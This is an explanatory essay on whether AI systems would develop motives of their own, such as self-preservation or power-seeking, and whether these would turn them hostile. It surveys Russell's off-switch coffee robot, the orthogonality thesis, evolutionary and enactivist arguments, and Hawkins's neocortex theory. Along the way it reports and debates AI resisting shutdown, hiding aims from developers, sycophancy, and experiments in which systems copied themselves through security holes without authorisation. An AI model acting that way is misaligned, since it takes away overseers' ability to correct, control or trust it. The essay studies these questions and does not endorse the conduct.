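# Would AI systems have motives of their own, and would those motives be hostile to humans?

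## What it means for a machine to have a motive

Researchers have argued for decades about whether AI systems would develop motives of their own, such as a will to survive or a desire for power, and whether those motives would make them hostile to people. Some neuroscientists and computer scientists hold that a machine will want nothing unless someone designs it to, because in animals such motives come from evolution or from old parts of the brain. Others reply that almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources, and that training can produce motives nobody chose.

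Much of the argument has centered on one example, a robot whose only order is to fetch a cup of coffee and which somebody might switch off on the way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) that the robot would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were switched off. Three years later, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, published the opposite view in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. Russell raised the coffee robot with them in a public exchange, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, and stressed that it had "no built-in survival instinct" and no hatred of anyone. LeCun answered that the robot's concern for itself would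 vanish once the coffee arrived, and that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such an order without safeguards.

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026), Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, said that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will work out that it needs to survive. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that people don't work like that. Someone sent to get coffee, she said, doesn't start amassing the world's resources to make sure nobody can stop them.

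There are two questions here, and answering yes to one doesn't settle the other. The first is whether a machine would have motives of its own, meaning ends that nobody gave it. The second is whether its motives, wherever they came from, would make it hostile to people.

Hunger is a motive of people's own, which evolution gave them without their choosing it, and it is mostly harmless. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that hunger is completely compatible with being a good person, although almost anyone would lie or steal if there were no other way to eat. A machine could also have a mostly harmless motive of its own. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, imagines a robot that really cares about its own upkeep, so it asks whether a job could wait until tomorrow. Such a robot would be a nuisance to its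 owner but not necessarily a threat.

Russell's coffee robot is the reverse case. People gave it its purpose, and it has an interest in staying switched on only because that serves the purpose, yet it may end up disabling the person at the switch. For HAL, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the answer to both questions is yes. Mitchell's example of a system for which both answers are no is Sora, a program that generates videos and that nobody worries is guarding its power supply.

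Hostility means aiming to harm people. A machine can also harm people through indifference, or because it needs something that they need too. The coffee robot is dangerous in this way without being hostile. Nor does a conflict of goals have to end in disaster. Nation-states have conflicting goals and mostly do not destroy one another. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne grant this point to a critic, but add that much of that peace depends on deterrence, which requires opponents of roughly comparable power.

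### Ends, means and drives

An intrinsic motive, or final goal, is something a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental motive is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. The same thing can be wanted in both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. A merely instrumental motive disappears when the goal it serves is removed. In the coffee case, the coffee is the final goal and staying switched on is instrumental, which is why LeCun can say that the robot's attachment to itself ends once it delivers the coffee.

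Instrumental motives are fairly easy to explain. If someone wants one thing and works out that a second thing would make it more likely, they come to want the second thing too, and they want it more strongly the more useful it looks. The origin of intrinsic motives is far more contested, even for humans, and this complicates the debate about machines. Some human intrinsic motives may be innate, such as the desire for pleasure, food or gentle touch, but others, such as wanting a particular hockey team to win, are not.

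A drive is a standing motive built into an organism or machine, as hunger and fear are in animals. A standing motive persists even while it has no effect, as when a person wants new skates for months but thinks of them only now and then. Stephen Omohundro, an early writer on the subject, called self-protection and similar tendencies "basic drives" of AI, meaning that they will be present unless someone counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that the term suggests an inner tug which willpower may or may not resist. He noted that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Self-preservation refers only to behaviour. It covers anything that prevents, delays or reverses a system's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the cause.

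An agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal and adjusts them as results come in. Reinforcement learning is a common way to produce one. The designers write a reward function, a rule that assigns a score to outcomes (say, 1 for a delivered coffee and 0 for anything else). The system tries different actions, and an algorithm alters the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

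A machine's motives cannot be inferred directly from its reward function. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, comes close to equating the reward function with the machine's final goal, at least if "goal" is just a label for a pattern of behaviour. Eric Drexler, a long-standing critic of the idea that AI has inborn drives, rejects that equation in *The Resource Frame* (2026). He argues that rewards adjust the system during training, and that training a program to win a game does not thereby train it to want to play often, or at all. The two views are partly compatible, since a system may be very good at scoring within a game and have no tendency to seek out games.

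### How a language model becomes an agent

Most of today's debate concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how they are made in stages. Developers start with a neural network, a large set of simple connected units whose connection strengths are called weights. In pre-training, the network predicts what comes next in enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights after each error. After billions or trillions of examples, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any piece of writing. In post-training, developers make the base model useful by training it further on chosen examples of the behaviour they want and by applying reinforcement learning, with rewards that come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks of whether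 the answer is right. To make an agent, they add software called scaffolding, which gives the model tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer, and lets it plan, act, observe the result and plan again. The user often gives the agent its goal in a typed sentence or two.

So a motive could come from the human writing, the examples, the rewards, the user's instruction, or the loop that keeps the agent working on that instruction. Some philosophers think that a system trained only on examples, with no rewards, cannot have goals, a view that Dung reports without endorsing. A participant in the discussion around *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* accepted the weaker claim that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay consistent over time unless a prompt or scaffold tries to give them some. If that is right, it is only limited comfort,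 because scaffolding is meant to supply a lasting goal. The question of motives then applies to the whole agent as well as to the bare model inside it.

### Two senses of "motive"

In the functional sense, a system has a motive if it reliably steers towards some outcome even when circumstances change. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would probably kill us. Its online supplement uses "want" in this functional sense. According to the supplement's *Learning to Want*, an AI wants something if it behaves as though it does, anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, with or without feelings. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, also in the supplement, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which played doggedly but without any human-like passion.

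The most widely held philosophical theory of desire is close to this. In its usual form, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The simplest version leaves out belief, and so wrongly implies that a person with a stutter desires to stutter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Including belief makes the functional sense testable, because one can change the circumstances and check whether the behaviour changes while the outcome stays the same.

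Motives in this sense come in degrees. The computer scientist David Bau (2026) remarks that a plant "wants" sunlight the way a thermostat "wants" a temperature, and that one can describe the whole process mechanically. A thermostat has one response to one measurement, and if someone unplugs the heater, it can do nothing else to raise the temperature. Deep Blue could respond to nearly any position on the chessboard, but to nothing outside the game. An agent that searches for another copy when a file is locked, and writes to a colleague when the search fails, is much further along the same scale.

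The richer sense requires that something matter to the system itself. Pleasure-based theories of desire use this sense, since they tie wanting to a disposition to feel good or bad about how things seem to be. So does Di Paolo's view that a machine would need a precarious, self-maintaining body before it could care about anything. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly argues that language models have no real goals because they have no "locus of interest", no agent whose future survival is at stake. He concludes that when a model seems to deceive, it isn't really deceiving. Other philosophers are more willing to take talk of goals literally. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories of belief and desire and concludes that many of them allow agents built on language models to have both, though a theory that demands human-like inner workings might not.

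We can ask whether a machine is safe without settling whether the outcome it steers towards matters to it. Someone who stands in the way of that outcome faces the same risk either way. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell argues that the machine resists being switched off because of the objective it has, not because it "wants to stay alive". People who doubt that AI wants anything make a similar point about harm. Boudry allows that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough, and Mitchell warned in Quanta Magazine that systems with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing".

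The richer sense of motive has some bearing on safety because it may change what we should expect a machine to do. Di Paolo's robot would put its own existence before the errand, whereas Russell's would try to survive in order to complete the errand. The richer sense also matters a great deal to what people might owe machines, which is a separate subject.

The functional sense is easier to define than to apply. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems grow more capable, since a system with bad goals may behave well for as long as doing so is useful to it. Two agents with different final goals can act identically in every test anyone thinks to run, but safety researchers want to know how they would act in situations nobody tested.

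### Intelligence does not fix the ends

The standard reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent machine would arrive at sensible goals is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An extremely capable machine could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible. It does not cover how likely each one is, or how hard it would be to give a machine a goal that people would be happy with.

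People who think AI is harmless also rely on a version of the idea that intelligence and goals are separate. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018). Zador and LeCun write in Scientific American that intelligence supplies the means to a goal, never the goal itself, and Drexler calls intelligence and goals orthogonal. Their conclusion is the opposite of Bostrom's. Zador and LeCun reason that if intelligence brings no goals with it, it will serve whatever goals we set, whereas Bostrom reasons that nothing in the intelligence will correct those goals if we set them badly.

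Bostrom assumes an agent has some final goal and asks which goals are possible. Pinker and Drexler also claim that a system can be highly intelligent with no goals of its own, and Drexler thinks current systems are mostly like this, applying their abilities when someone gives them a task. That is a claim about how people build machines, and the orthogonality thesis neither supports it nor counts against it.

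Present-day training offers some evidence for the thesis. Dung observes that developers can train a system to excel at nearly any reward function, such as the score in a video game, if rewards are not too rare. He leaves open whether just any reward function could also produce the broad competence of a superintelligence. Other philosophers object that skill at moral reasoning might come with intelligence and improve a machine's goals.

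### Where a motive could come from

If intelligence doesn't supply a machine's goals, something else must. Natural selection did so in animals, and on one view only evolution, or a living body that has to keep itself going, can. Engineers might also give a machine motives by copying the brain. Much would depend on whether they copied only the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that is central to perception, planning and language, or also the older structures beneath it and whatever scores thoughts and plans as good or bad. A machine with an ordinary goal could also acquire a motive through planning, as the coffee robot does, by working out that staying in operation would help it reach that goal. Finally, a model might pick up motives in training, from the human writing it learns to predict or from the rewards it learns to earn.

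Even Drexler accepts that reinforcement learning, imitation of people and certain designs can each lead to goal-directed and self-preserving behaviour. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on choices that developers could make differently, whereas a drive fundamental to the system would be much harder to counter.

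## Whether drives require evolution or a living body

Animals evolved an instinct to stay alive because those that avoided danger left more offspring, and over many generations the avoidance became part of the nervous system. Zador and LeCun argue in Scientific American that a machine without that evolutionary history will not have the instinct.

Zador and LeCun argue that even a sentient AI would not want to take over the world. They write that people link intelligence with power because, among our often violent primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals rise in the group and so have more offspring. But in their view, intelligence is one adaptation among others, like horns or sharp claws, and doesn't create a wish to dominate. The goals of surviving and reproducing come from natural selection, which fixed them as instincts even in the simplest organisms. AI systems did not go through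 natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

Zador and LeCun cite other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy. The males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females don't seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over access to them. Zador and LeCun infer that seeking dominance is associated more with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest, but give no figures.

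Male and female elephants of one species presumably differ little in intelligence, yet they differ greatly in how much they fight over rank, so intelligence alone can't cause the fighting. But we can infer little from this about the drive to survive, since a female elephant that never contests rank will still run from a fire. There are special cases, such as the honeybee that dies when it stings, but every animal descends from survivors, so we should not expect to find a clever species that is indifferent to its own death.

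Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have selected chess computers for greater ability for decades, and that the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but have become no harder to control. This supports Zador and LeCun, because the programs are highly skilled yet show no trace of a survival instinct. The support is limited, because chess programs such as Deep Blue respond to nothing outside the game and have no way to protect their power supply.

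The argument also has a logical gap. If animals' survival instincts come from natural selection, a machine that never went through selection will lack an instinct with that origin. But it could still acquire a motive to survive in another way, perhaps by planning, which Russell and LeCun later argued about online, or by learning from human writing. Ruling out any such motive would require showing that evolution is the only possible source, which the article doesn't try to do.

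Steven Pinker made much the same case four years earlier in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), where he accused people who fear AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He attributed despots and serial killers to testosterone-sensitive circuits that natural selection shaped in one species of primate. He found it telling that few people who predict disaster imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone. In Popular Science he added that a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. He also expected slow progress in AI to leave plenty of time for safeguards. Progress has not been slow, but his argument about evolution doesn't depend on its pace.

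Pinker's example of women has the same limit as the elephant example. Boudry, writing for Human Progress, approvingly quotes a later version but concedes in a footnote that women also have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their goals. A machine with that psychology might have no interest in ruling the world but still object to being switched off. The shmoos show that a clever, self-sacrificing mind is conceivable. Whether designers could "just as easily" build one depends on their method, and training a modern AI system is much more like breeding an animal than drawing up a blueprint.

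### What natural selection requires

Zador and LeCun assume that AI doesn't go through natural selection. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals in a population vary, they resemble the individuals they came from, and some variants leave more copies than others. None of these conditions requires DNA, so they can apply to languages, car designs or software.

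Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets all three conditions for natural selection. Companies and armies adapt their systems to different jobs, which produces variety. They build new systems from old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before. People copy the systems that serve them well and drop the others. Hendrycks stresses that the copies needn't be exact, since the mathematics of selection requires only that each version resemble the last.

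A small calculation shows how much these conditions can do. Suppose that 1% of AI systems have some trait, that new systems inherit it faithfully, and that people copy the systems with the trait 10% more often per generation than the systems without it. The ratio of systems with the trait to systems without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each time. If p is the share of systems with the trait after n generations, then

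p / (1 − p) = (1/99) × 1.1ⁿ

After one generation, the trait's share rises only from 1% to about 1.1%, which nobody would notice. It reaches about 10% after 25 generations, about 54% after 50, and more than 99% after 100. The trait can spread this way without anyone wanting it to or knowing that it exists.

The trait becomes rarer just as steadily if developers copy it less. With a 10% disadvantage, only about one system in 19,000 still has it after 50 generations. Developers can also stop the trait from spreading without catching every system that has it. If it brings a 10% advantage, finding and discarding one in eleven of those systems each generation cancels the advantage. The trait becomes rarer if they catch more than that, but it still spreads if it is hard to detect and they catch only one in twenty.

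How long fifty generations take also depends on what counts as a generation. If each new flagship model from a company is one generation, fifty take years. Hendrycks expects AI systems eventually to design their successors, at which point many generations could pass within minutes.

The arithmetic of selection is the same for any trait, whether it is politeness or a tendency to become hard to uninstall. Someone can therefore accept that AI systems undergo selection in Lewontin's sense without accepting much about what they will be like, since the dispute is over which traits get copied.

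### Competition and breeding

Hendrycks thinks competition favours selfish traits. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, is selfish in this sense because it makes an ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both of them. A male lion is also selfish when he kills another male's cubs so that their mother will mate with him, and a gene that made lions kind to all cubs would not last long.

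The selection pressure on AI comes from business competition and rivalry between states. If one company instructs its agent never to break the law and a competitor instructs its agent not to get caught, the competitor's agent has more options. It will sometimes do better, and other companies will adopt agents like it. Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to self-preservation. Owners are more likely to switch off a system that is easy to remove than one that has become part of an organisation's daily work, so the harder one to remove stays in use and influences later systems. A system that says "please don't turn me off" may last longer for a similar reason, whether or not it feels anything.

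This definition of selfishness is so broad that it is only loosely connected with motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. Hendrycks calls an AI selfish when it automates a task and leaves people jobless, even though it may not know what a human is. He also grants that selfishness in his sense doesn't always lead to self-preservation or power-seeking. An animal may pass on more of its genes by giving up resources to its offspring, or by dying for its relatives. So selection could fill the world with AI systems that are selfish in this sense, and perhaps hard to get rid of, but have nothing like a drive to live.

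In *The Selfish Machine* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied that Hendrycks conflates two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover selection of any kind, including a farmer's choice of which sheep to breed. The kind that reliably produces selfish animals is blind selection, in which nobody chooses. When somebody chooses, the outcome depends on what they want. Breeders, for example, made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding.

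Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich think AI systems qualify because people decide which ones to build, release and copy. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild with other language models and leaving slightly altered offspring. AI development also differs from ordinary evolution in that companies borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and engineers make large, deliberate changes rather than small, random ones.

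Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated animals and machines can still be dangerous. People have bred vicious dogs, and an army could breed lethal machines. But the danger would then come from the army's aims, and the machines could be lethal without any will to survive.

Hendrycks anticipated the point about breeders. In an appendix, he writes that people nominally in control often have little real choice. A developer who picks the more competitive system over the safer one is responding to market pressure, and Hendrycks sees little use in calling this artificial selection when competition determines the result. On that view, nearly all industrial AI development counts as natural selection.

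Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want to arrive alive and regulators insist on it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy. They accept that AI is a harder case, because it can go wrong in far more ways than a reactor and its engineers don't understand its inner workings nearly as well. They don't think this limited understanding makes selection blind, because farmers bred plants for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Some of those experiments went wrong, though, and potato breeding has often produced poisonous plants.

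The comparison with planes is flawed because people can tell when a plane crashes, while a person using a chatbot often can't tell a correct answer from a pleasing one. Hendrycks treats sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear, as an example of a system that spreads by appearing useful. Boudry instead cites it as a sign that domestication is working, since the pressure for obedience is so strong that AI systems come out "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". Both are right that the trait comes from selection. People who select for helpfulness can evidently get something they didn't ask for, but sycophancy is close to the opposite of a wish to dominate.

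A cleverer system might work out what its breeders were looking for and hide its selfish aims from them. Boudry and Friederich agree that this could happen but object that the system would already have to be selfish, which is what the scenario is supposed to explain. For evolution to produce that selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers ever noticing and selecting against it. Concealment could let a selfish trait spread by reducing the share of systems that developers catch, but something else, such as a quirk of training, would have to produce the trait first.

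Breeding also has limits. In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular version of the paper, Boudry (2025) admits that thousands of years of domestication have not removed the instinct for self-preservation from cattle, sheep and pigs, which fight fiercely if someone tries to slaughter them without stunning them first. This may be less worrying for AI, because farmers began with wild animals that already had the instinct, and AI has no wild ancestor. But language models do learn from text written by humans, who have the instinct too.

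### If AI systems copied themselves

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutes behind the paper, presented it as a warning that such systems may soon emerge. Müller, Szathmáry and Steels separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems reproduce in an open environment and nobody sets the criteria. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral, but they are much less reassured by it than Boudry and Friederich are.

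They object that farmers select animals for traits like the taste of their milk, which don't affect whether people can control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people control animals because people have more of that ability. Boudry replies that chess computers became far more capable without becoming less obedient. This reply works less well for agents. Developers want an agent that finishes long tasks despite obstacles, and a person who tries to stop the task is also an obstacle. If persistence and resistance to interruption are linked, developers who select for one will also get the other.

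The three also point out that anyone can modify a model whose weights are public, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry answers that this was normal in the history of domestication. Thousands of farmers, each with their own preferences, produced the crops of medieval Europe, and a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. That is a fair point about the average system, but a single dangerous breed could do harm no matter how many gentle ones there were.

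Nobody in this dispute denies that blind selection could produce survival behaviour in software, and it has already done so on a small scale. In Tierra, a digital world that Boudry describes, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time with no human oversight. Over many generations they have produced parasites, parasites that live on other parasites, deception and arms races. These programs have little or no intelligence and no bodies. Tierra fits Zador and LeCun's account of where survival instincts come from fairly well, but that account also implies that a machine would not have to be alive to develop such instincts if people let it evolve.

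The disagreement is about how near that is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that its designers chose the programming tests that decide which agents produce offspring, so the process is still a form of breeding. In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting and made unauthorised copies by exploiting security holes in the host computer. They grant that evolution didn't cause this self-replication but argue that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

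*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022) argued that computers could not evolve into humans' successors unless they learned to replicate themselves completely without human help, and kept getting better at it. The experiments partly meet the first condition. But evolution also requires that the copies differ in ways they pass on, and that these differences affect which copies last. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators will struggle to apply the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

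Boudry thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose, and he supports a ban on self-replicating agents. He agrees with Müller and his co-authors that such systems would be hard to stamp out, because the copies best at evading each attempt would survive it, much as resistant bacteria survive antibiotics. But he expects a long arms race in which neither side wins outright, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. That comparison may be too reassuring, because an ordinary computer virus can't study the people trying to remove it and think of a response.

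*Robot Evolution* (2021) argues that evolving physical robots could do significant harm with only the intelligence of animals, especially if they cooperated in large numbers as ants and wasps do.

### Whether only a living thing can care

Cognitive scientists of the enactive school look for the source of motives in the living body. Francisco Varela, the Chilean neuroscientist who began this line of work, and the biologist Humberto Maturana coined the word "autopoiesis", meaning self-creation. As Quanta Magazine explains, the simplest example is a cell. Its chemical processes produce its parts, including the membrane around it, and the parts keep the processes going.

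In 2005 Di Paolo pointed out a tension between two of a cell's needs. It has to take in matter and energy to go on producing itself, but it also has to keep the outside out to remain a separate thing. The cell manages both by adjusting what passes through its membrane according to its current condition. Some things are therefore good for the cell and others are bad for it, because they affect whether it continues to exist. Enactivists believe that higher forms of caring, including our own, grow out of this.

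A language model is not in this situation. If a chatbot gives a terrible answer, its weights don't change. Nothing it writes helps to hold it together, so on the enactive view nothing is at stake for it and it can't care about anything, including its own survival. Di Paolo thinks a machine could care if its parts depended on one another and on their surroundings in a way that could cause the whole to fail. He imagines a robot whose skills fade unless it uses them, but which can overheat when it does. It would need those same skills to cool down or find energy, so whatever it did would affect whether it could keep going.

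Enactivists think a system has goals of its own only because it already has to keep itself in existence. If they are right, Hinton is wrong to treat self-preservation as a mere subgoal.

This is a plausible account of how organisms came to care about things, but it is harder to show that there is no other way. People sometimes knowingly die for a cause, so caring about something need not serve the survival of the one who cares. An enactivist can answer that only a living being could have come to care about the cause in the first place. That may be true, but the example of the cell doesn't show whether a precarious body is the only source of caring or one among others.

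Some researchers would like to build machines with bodily needs. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio made the best-known proposal, in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Homeostasis keeps a body's internal state, such as its temperature, within the limits compatible with life. Man and Damasio drew on work with soft materials to propose robots that would regulate themselves in a similar way. They argued that such a robot might have its own source of motivation and an equivalent of feelings with which to evaluate its behaviour, and that this would make it work better.

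*Self-Concern Across Scales* (2022) argues that present machines are far from this. AI agents, even those with robot bodies, typically neither age nor die, and in simulated evolution the engineers choose what counts as fitness. But the paper also argues that a machine would not need to go through exactly the same processes as living things to adapt as they do.

Engineers would build a survival drive into a homeostatic robot, so the drive would not come from natural selection. Zador and LeCun could accept this, since people would have set the goal. In Human Progress, Boudry opposes giving robots such a drive. He rejects Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must protect its own existence, and says an AI should always be indifferent when authorised people shut it down. Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot. He told Quanta Magazine that you probably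 couldn't send one to Mars, because it would say the trip was too risky and suggest that you go.

Even if the enactive view is right about caring, a machine without a precarious body might still resist being switched off, because a system can act to preserve itself without caring whether it survives. The programs in Tierra care about nothing, and the ones that persist are the ones whose behaviour gets them copied. Russell's coffee robot only has to choose the action that scores better, which it can do without caring about its own existence or how things turn out. Unlike the coffee robot, a robot of the kind Di Paolo describes would have the same reason to protect itself after the errand as before it.

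## Whether a neocortex alone would have goals

Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist who co-founded the research company Numenta, also traces motives to biology. He thinks the drives to survive and reproduce come from the "old brain", his name for the brain structures beneath the neocortex, while the neocortex learns how the world works and has no desires. He expects engineers to build intelligent machines by copying the principles of the neocortex. In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview about his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he said that such a machine would have no desire to live "unless somehow we put it into that system".

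### How the Thousand Brains theory works

The neocortex makes up about three quarters of the human brain's volume. Hawkins describes it as roughly 150,000 columns packed side by side, each with about 100,000 neurons. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all the columns run much the same circuit, and that one deals with sight and another with touch mainly because they receive different inputs. Hawkins adds that each column learns complete models of objects, so a person has thousands of models of a coffee cup spread across the neocortex rather than a single master copy.

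A column builds its models through movement. Suppose a fingertip is resting on the side of a cup. To predict what the finger will feel if it slides upwards, the column has to track where the fingertip is relative to the cup. This requires a reference frame, a set of coordinates fixed to the cup, in which the rim has one location and the handle another. Each movement brings in a new feature at a new location, which rules out some of the objects the finger might be touching. When a prediction is wrong, the column corrects its model.

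Columns can reach an answer faster by voting. Suppose one finger touches a rim, which could belong to a cup or a bowl, and another touches a handle, which could belong to a cup or a suitcase. When the columns pool their candidates, only the cup fits both. They also have to allow for the distance between the fingers. *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (2026) explains that in Monty, a computer program based on the theory, each module shifts the votes it receives by the displacement between the two sensors. Monty recognises objects in fewer steps when it has more modules.

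Hawkins thinks this circuit evolved from older structures in and around the hippocampus, which animals use to map their surroundings. If he is right, similar cells should exist throughout the neocortex, and he said in the interview that experimenters were starting to find them. He also believes that people use reference frames to think about democracy and mathematics, but that claim is much harder to test.

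Hawkins compares the finished model to a map, which "has no intent about things," as he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast. A city map shows the way to the hospital and the bank, and a doctor and a bank robber can use it equally well. In the same way, he thinks, whether someone is kind or a cheat depends on how the rest of the brain uses the model in the neocortex. Just as a person can study apes without being one, a machine could model people's desires in detail without sharing them.

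Hawkins says he is confident because he understands the mechanism. A computer cannot add a register, a small storage unit, to its own processor, whatever software it runs, and he thinks it equally impossible for a copy of the neocortex to give itself ambitions. But a processor's design places few limits on what its programs do, and Hawkins himself mentions that people write viruses on ordinary computers. Similarly, what the columns learn can vary even though their learning rule may be fixed. People acquire some goals during life, such as wanting a particular hockey team to win, so Hawkins needs a reason to think the columns could never learn one.

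### Goals inside the modules

Hawkins's own engineering project makes the map comparison harder to accept as it stands. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes the project's system, Monty, as built from learning modules modelled on cortical columns. Each module can propose "goal-states" for the motor system to carry out. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) lists a "Goal State Generator" as a component of every learning module.

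If a module's input fits two different objects, the module can use its models to calculate where a sensor should move to distinguish them, and send that position to the motor system as a goal. A goal can also be a change in the world, such as a pressed button. A high-level module can break an abstract goal into simpler ones for the modules below it. The motor system has no models of objects, so it relies on the modules for useful goals. Clay and colleagues compare this to the real neocortex, where every area, even those usually considered sensory, sends signals down to motor regions.

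So modules built like columns do form goals, at least in the functional sense, but those goals are instrumental. A module proposes a new sensor position because it would help identify the object, which is the task the designers set. Hawkins can therefore say that the modules work out how to reach ends that come from elsewhere.

A neocortex also differs from a printed map in that it has to gather its own information, while a map is drawn from someone else's survey. A system that learns by moving has to choose where to look next, and it can't do that well without some standard of what is worth finding out. It therefore needs at least one goal from the start, something like curiosity. In Monty's usual tests, a simulated sensor explores a single object in otherwise empty space, and the goal of naming that object is harmless. Clay and colleagues intend to move on to tasks in which the system manipulates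 its surroundings, where much more will depend on who sets the goals.

### The argument from emotion

A fuller argument for Hawkins's conclusion rests on the premises that emotions originate outside the neocortex and that the neocortex needs them to form goals. If both are true, a neocortex cut off from the rest of the brain has no goals of its own. A machine that copied only the neocortex would have none either, and its designers could choose which goals to add.

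The evidence that emotions originate outside the neocortex comes largely from Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals by stimulating deep brain structures. He identified seven basic emotional systems: seeking, lust, rage, fear, panic, care and play. All mammals seem to have them, although the neocortex varies greatly from species to species, which suggests that the emotions came first. On this account, learned emotions such as shame and contempt develop from the basic ones, and the neocortex can restrain an emotion but doesn't start it.

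The main evidence for the claim that goals need emotions comes from patients whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio studied. Brain damage had left them with greatly reduced emotions but largely intact intelligence. They made disastrous decisions and often could not decide at all. A thought experiment supports the same claim. Someone on a virtual-reality roller coaster means to enjoy the ride to the end, but starts to feel sick and soon wants only to take off the goggles. Without the nausea, the rider would not have formed the new goal.

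Defenders of the argument concede that this support is indirect, since nobody knows exactly where and how emotions arise beneath the cortex. The roller coaster example also shows only that a feeling can create a goal, not that every goal requires one. The rider might instead take off the goggles after remembering a dentist's appointment. Attributing this solely to fear of toothache assumes that every goal has a feeling behind it. The case that emotions are necessary still depends on the idea that reference frames are maps and maps have no goals, which is the point in dispute.

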